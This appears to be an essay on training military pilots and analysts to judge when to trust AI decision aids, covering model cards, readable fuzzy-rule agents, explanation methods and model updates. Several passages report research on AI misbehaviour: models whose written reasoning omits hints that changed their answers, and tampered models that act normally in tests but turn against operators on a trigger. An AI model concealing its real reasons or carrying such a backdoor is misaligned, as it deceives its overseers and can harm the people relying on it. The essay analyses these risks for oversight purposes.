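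An instructor can turn such figures into a rule for when to check the model. Suppose 50 images have one to four lights and 50 have none. If the model reports a light in 31 of the first group and 7 of the second, its "yes" is right 82% of the time and its "no" only 69%. Operators should therefore check the model more carefully when it reports no light, and a pilot could apply the same rule to a contact the model hasn't flagged.

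To build such a course for a fighter, an air force would need records of pilots facing the same decisions with and without the aid, along with the right answers. Exercises could supply the records and the answers for the situations they include.

### Typical errors and familiar conditions

Mueller, Hoffman, Klein and colleagues have proposed a less automated approach, cognitive tutorials, which use examples to teach a system's strengths, limits and typical mistakes. A tutorial on a target classifier might show three images in which the classifier mistook a fuel truck for a missile launcher, explain what they have in common, and have the trainee pick a fourth image likely to cause the same mistake.

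The explanation of what the errors have in common is a human guess about the model and may be wrong. A vivid error may also take up more of a course than a common one. In an earlier experiment summarised by Mozannar and colleagues, participants studied examples and described where an AI was weak. Only half described the weak areas correctly, and that half performed significantly better. The researchers could check the descriptions because they had built the weaknesses into the AI. With a real model, an instructor can check a suspected pattern only by finding new cases that fit it and seeing whether the model fails on them.

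Operators can also learn which conditions the training data covered. Maven is the Pentagon's system for finding objects of interest in drone and satellite imagery. According to ARI, its image-recognition component initially had suitable training data only from places such as Afghanistan, and it was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine after Russia's invasion. Developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. An analyst who knew where the training images came from could have expected it to perform poorly in Ukraine before seeing any errors.

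ARI wants Congress to require a "model card" for each military AI system before the Pentagon awards a contract. The card would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which testers validated the system, its known failures, and the uses it is not certified for. An instructor could teach operators much of this in an hour.

The training conditions for air-combat agents can be very narrow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) compares 22 studies. Most of the agents in these studies learn through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and receives a score for the results. One agent, built by a Lockheed Martin team for a DARPA contest, learned from fights between two simulated F-16s armed only with cannon, and it had full information about its opponent during training. A pilot who knows this has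 good reason to doubt the agent against a different aircraft, or when the radar loses track of the opponent.

But a model can be unsafe to trust even when the situation falls inside its training conditions. ARI describes image-recognition software that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign because of a few pieces of tape. An ordinary road in daylight would match any description of the training data. A pilot can check terrain, weather and aircraft type against a card, but the model may be responding to something the card doesn't mention.

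### Models built to be readable

Designers can avoid some of these problems by building an aid from the start with rules that people can read. One method is fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. A fuzzy rule might be "if the contact is close and closing fast, the threat is high". If a contact counts as "close" to degree 0.9 and "closing fast" to degree 0.8, a common method takes the smaller number and applies the rule with strength 0.8. Software can then test many versions of the rules and their settings in simulated fights, keep the ones that win, and combine them into new versions. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) cites an air-combat agent that Ernest and colleagues built with this "genetic fuzzy" method.

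A pilot can read every rule in such an agent, and the parameters are again interpretable. The words can still mislead, because the software may have extended "close" out to 70 miles. The number of possible rules also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With three labels for each input, such as "close", "medium" and "far", five inputs allow 243 combinations and ten allow 59,049. Designers can divide the problem into smaller rule sets, but a pilot then has to learn how the sets interact.

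Readable systems may also fight less well. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) describes decision trees as easy to interpret but unable to cover every combat situation. Its learned agent succeeded in 85.75% of simulated fights against an opponent controlled by one particular decision tree. A better tree might have narrowed this large advantage.

Some designs keep only part of the system readable. Pierron and Lahire describe work by Kuroswiski and colleagues in which written rules generate the candidate manoeuvres and a learned network chooses among them. An instructor could teach pilots the list of candidates, and therefore what the agent will never do, even though nobody can fully explain its choices. The Lockheed Martin agent switched between separately trained "aggressive", "conservative" and "control zone" modes. A display could show which mode is active,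 but the mode's name describes what the designers intended and does not guarantee how the agent will fly.

### Explaining agents that learned air combat

Other researchers have tried to explain learned agents after training. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (2023) uses a method called reward decomposition, which splits the agent's expected score into meaningful parts. In an invented example, an agent turns right because it expects 5 points for pointing at the enemy, 3 for getting behind it and 1 for keeping a good distance. A pilot can see from this which goal dominates. However, the numbers do not show why the agent expects those points or whether it will get them, so a pilot could not tell from them if the agent had badly overestimated its chance of getting behind the enemy.

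In the 2024 dogfight study, researchers instead examined how their agent flew and found that it used the yo-yo, a standard manoeuvre in which a pilot climbs or dives to adjust the rate of turn. A familiar name makes an agent's behaviour easier to follow, but it may also lead pilots to assume that the agent will use the manoeuvre when they would, even though this agent learned only what earned points in its simulator.

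*Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts several explanation methods to simulated fights involving more than one learned agent. It presents the results as useful for training military personnel, but the abstract reports no trial with pilots. The 2023 study uses two worked cases to demonstrate how experts and non-experts could evaluate and debug an agent, but it doesn't measure anyone's decisions. *Explainable Basic-Fighter-Maneuver Decision Support Scheme for Piloting Within-Visual-Range Air Combat* (Wang, Tu and colleagues) deals more directly with pilots, describing an aid that recommends manoeuvres to them. The work starts from a database of engagements and the features that pilots use to choose a manoeuvre.

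So there is little sign that anyone has tested explanations of learned combat agents on pilots under controlled conditions. In its Air Combat Evolution flights, DARPA measured pilots' trust in such agents, but not the effect of explaining them. This may be partly due to the field's priorities. Pierron and Lahire sort the limitations that researchers report into four groups: unrealistic sensors, narrow scenarios, assumed perfect communications and slow computation. Explainability is not among them, and most of the research is on agents meant to fight without a person.

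Explanations can be tested on pilots. In *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat*, military pilots fought one another in a simulator with three versions of a display. One showed the zones in which their own and the enemy's missiles could succeed, another showed only the enemy's zones, and the third showed neither. Researchers could compare explanations of a learned agent in the same way, and should include some bad advice that the pilots ought to reject.

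### Reasons written by a language model

Aids built on language models seem to remove the problem, because they can generate explanations in plain English. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how a targeting team might use one to combine intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels, sources and estimates of civilian harm. They report that Anthropic's model Claude is already part of the Maven Smart System.

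A language model's explanation is also generated text, and it may not describe what produced the recommendation. In the multiple-choice experiment, Mozannar and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain each of its answers in one sentence. The model had already given the answer, so the explanation can't have caused it.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in about 25% of those cases, and in DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. Later models may do better or worse, so an air force would have to repeat the test on the model it uses.

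In a targeting cell, an officer might ask the aid, "Is this the launcher we have been looking for?" The aid answers yes mainly because the question suggested that answer, but it gives as its reasons that the vehicle's length and heat signature match a launcher. The officer checks both, finds that they are correct, and becomes more confident, even though a bus with a warm engine might match just as well. Training the officer to read the stated reasons as the aid's decision process would have made this mistake more likely.

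Stated reasons are still useful as a list of claims to check. Instructors could teach officers to ask neutral questions and to look for evidence that would distinguish a launcher from a bus. Training could also show officers how the aid's answer changes when someone removes one report or rewords the question. This shows what the aid responds to in those cases, whatever reasons it gives.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to buy only systems whose written reasoning is readable and faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system reached its output. They also want operators and commanders to learn how such aids fail. That training would help with some failures more than others. An officer can guard against an aid's tendency to agree with the user by changing the question, but training data that an enemy has corrupted is much harder to guard against because the officer has no visible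 condition to look for.

### What an update does to earlier training

When engineers change a threshold in a rule-based aid, an instructor can work out which contacts the change affects. Retraining a network can change thousands of parameters at once and alter the aid's behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change. An update can therefore improve the aid but make pilots worse at using it, because it no longer behaves as they expect.

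Suppose the old version of the aid is right about 90 of 100 contacts, and all 10 errors involve aircraft that cross ahead. Pilots have learned to check those contacts and they correct every error, so they make 100 right decisions. The new version is right about 94 contacts, but its 6 errors all involve aircraft that approach head-on. Pilots still check the crossing contacts and accept the rest, so they miss all 6 errors and make 94 right decisions, 6 fewer than they made with the less accurate version.

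Bansal, Nushi and colleagues described this trade-off in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019). They proposed penalising a new version of a model during training for mistakes the old version did not make. This protects what users have learned, but may reduce the new version's accuracy somewhat.

Current policy proposals address this problem less. ARI's certification would take place before the contract is awarded, so the card could soon be out of date. Rosen and Anderson-Samways call for updated training requirements but do not say when a software change should require operators to retrain. CSET's proposed qualification standards would be a natural place for such a rule.

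One workable procedure is to run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 recorded contacts. If they disagree on 300, and most of those are aircraft approaching head-on at low altitude, an instructor can teach that change and test pilots on it before they fly with the new version. If the 300 have nothing in common that a pilot could recognise, a short briefing won't be enough. The squadron would have to treat the update as a new aid and requalify its pilots, and it would need the new software in its simulators before requalification.

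### Teachable limits or tested performance

Some people conclude that armed forces should use learned aids only where operators can learn the aids' limits. ARI's card would support this by listing the uses for which a system is not certified. ARI also regards brittleness and opacity as design problems that operators can't be expected to fix. The argument is strongest where the enemy chooses the conditions and a wrong recommendation kills people. However, a force that gives up a more accurate aid for a more teachable one may lose aircraft as a result. Knowing a limit also doesn't help much if an enemy can push the fight beyond it and leave pilots without an aid they have come to depend on.

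Others argue that good performance in tests can be enough. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, points out that US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude more reliably than even an elite pilot, and intervening makes a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, pilots must "remain out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. Kahn wants armed forces to manage the risk of AI through doctrine and rigorous training as well as testing, and she warns that just placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

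The catapult is a favourable case because launches resemble one another, no enemy interferes with the computer's inputs, and engineers programmed the computer to do one thing. Air combat differs on each point. Tests can also miss deliberate sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways cite research suggesting that a tampered model can behave normally in testing, act against its operators when a particular trigger appears, and keep this hidden behaviour despite standard safety measures.

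Relying on test results also changes the operator's role. Suppose pilots know only that an aid is right 98% of the time and can't tell which 2% of its recommendations are wrong. Their best policy is to accept everything, so asking them to approve each recommendation only adds delay. The useful human decision comes earlier, when someone judges whether today's conditions are close enough to the tested ones to switch the aid on. That person needs to know what the tests covered, but doesn't need to understand the network.

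This makes some uses much easier to justify than others. An analyst with an hour to check each satellite image can catch many of a learned aid's mistakes without knowing in advance where they will occur. A pilot with four seconds doesn't have time to do that, so the air force has to know before take-off where the aid can be trusted.
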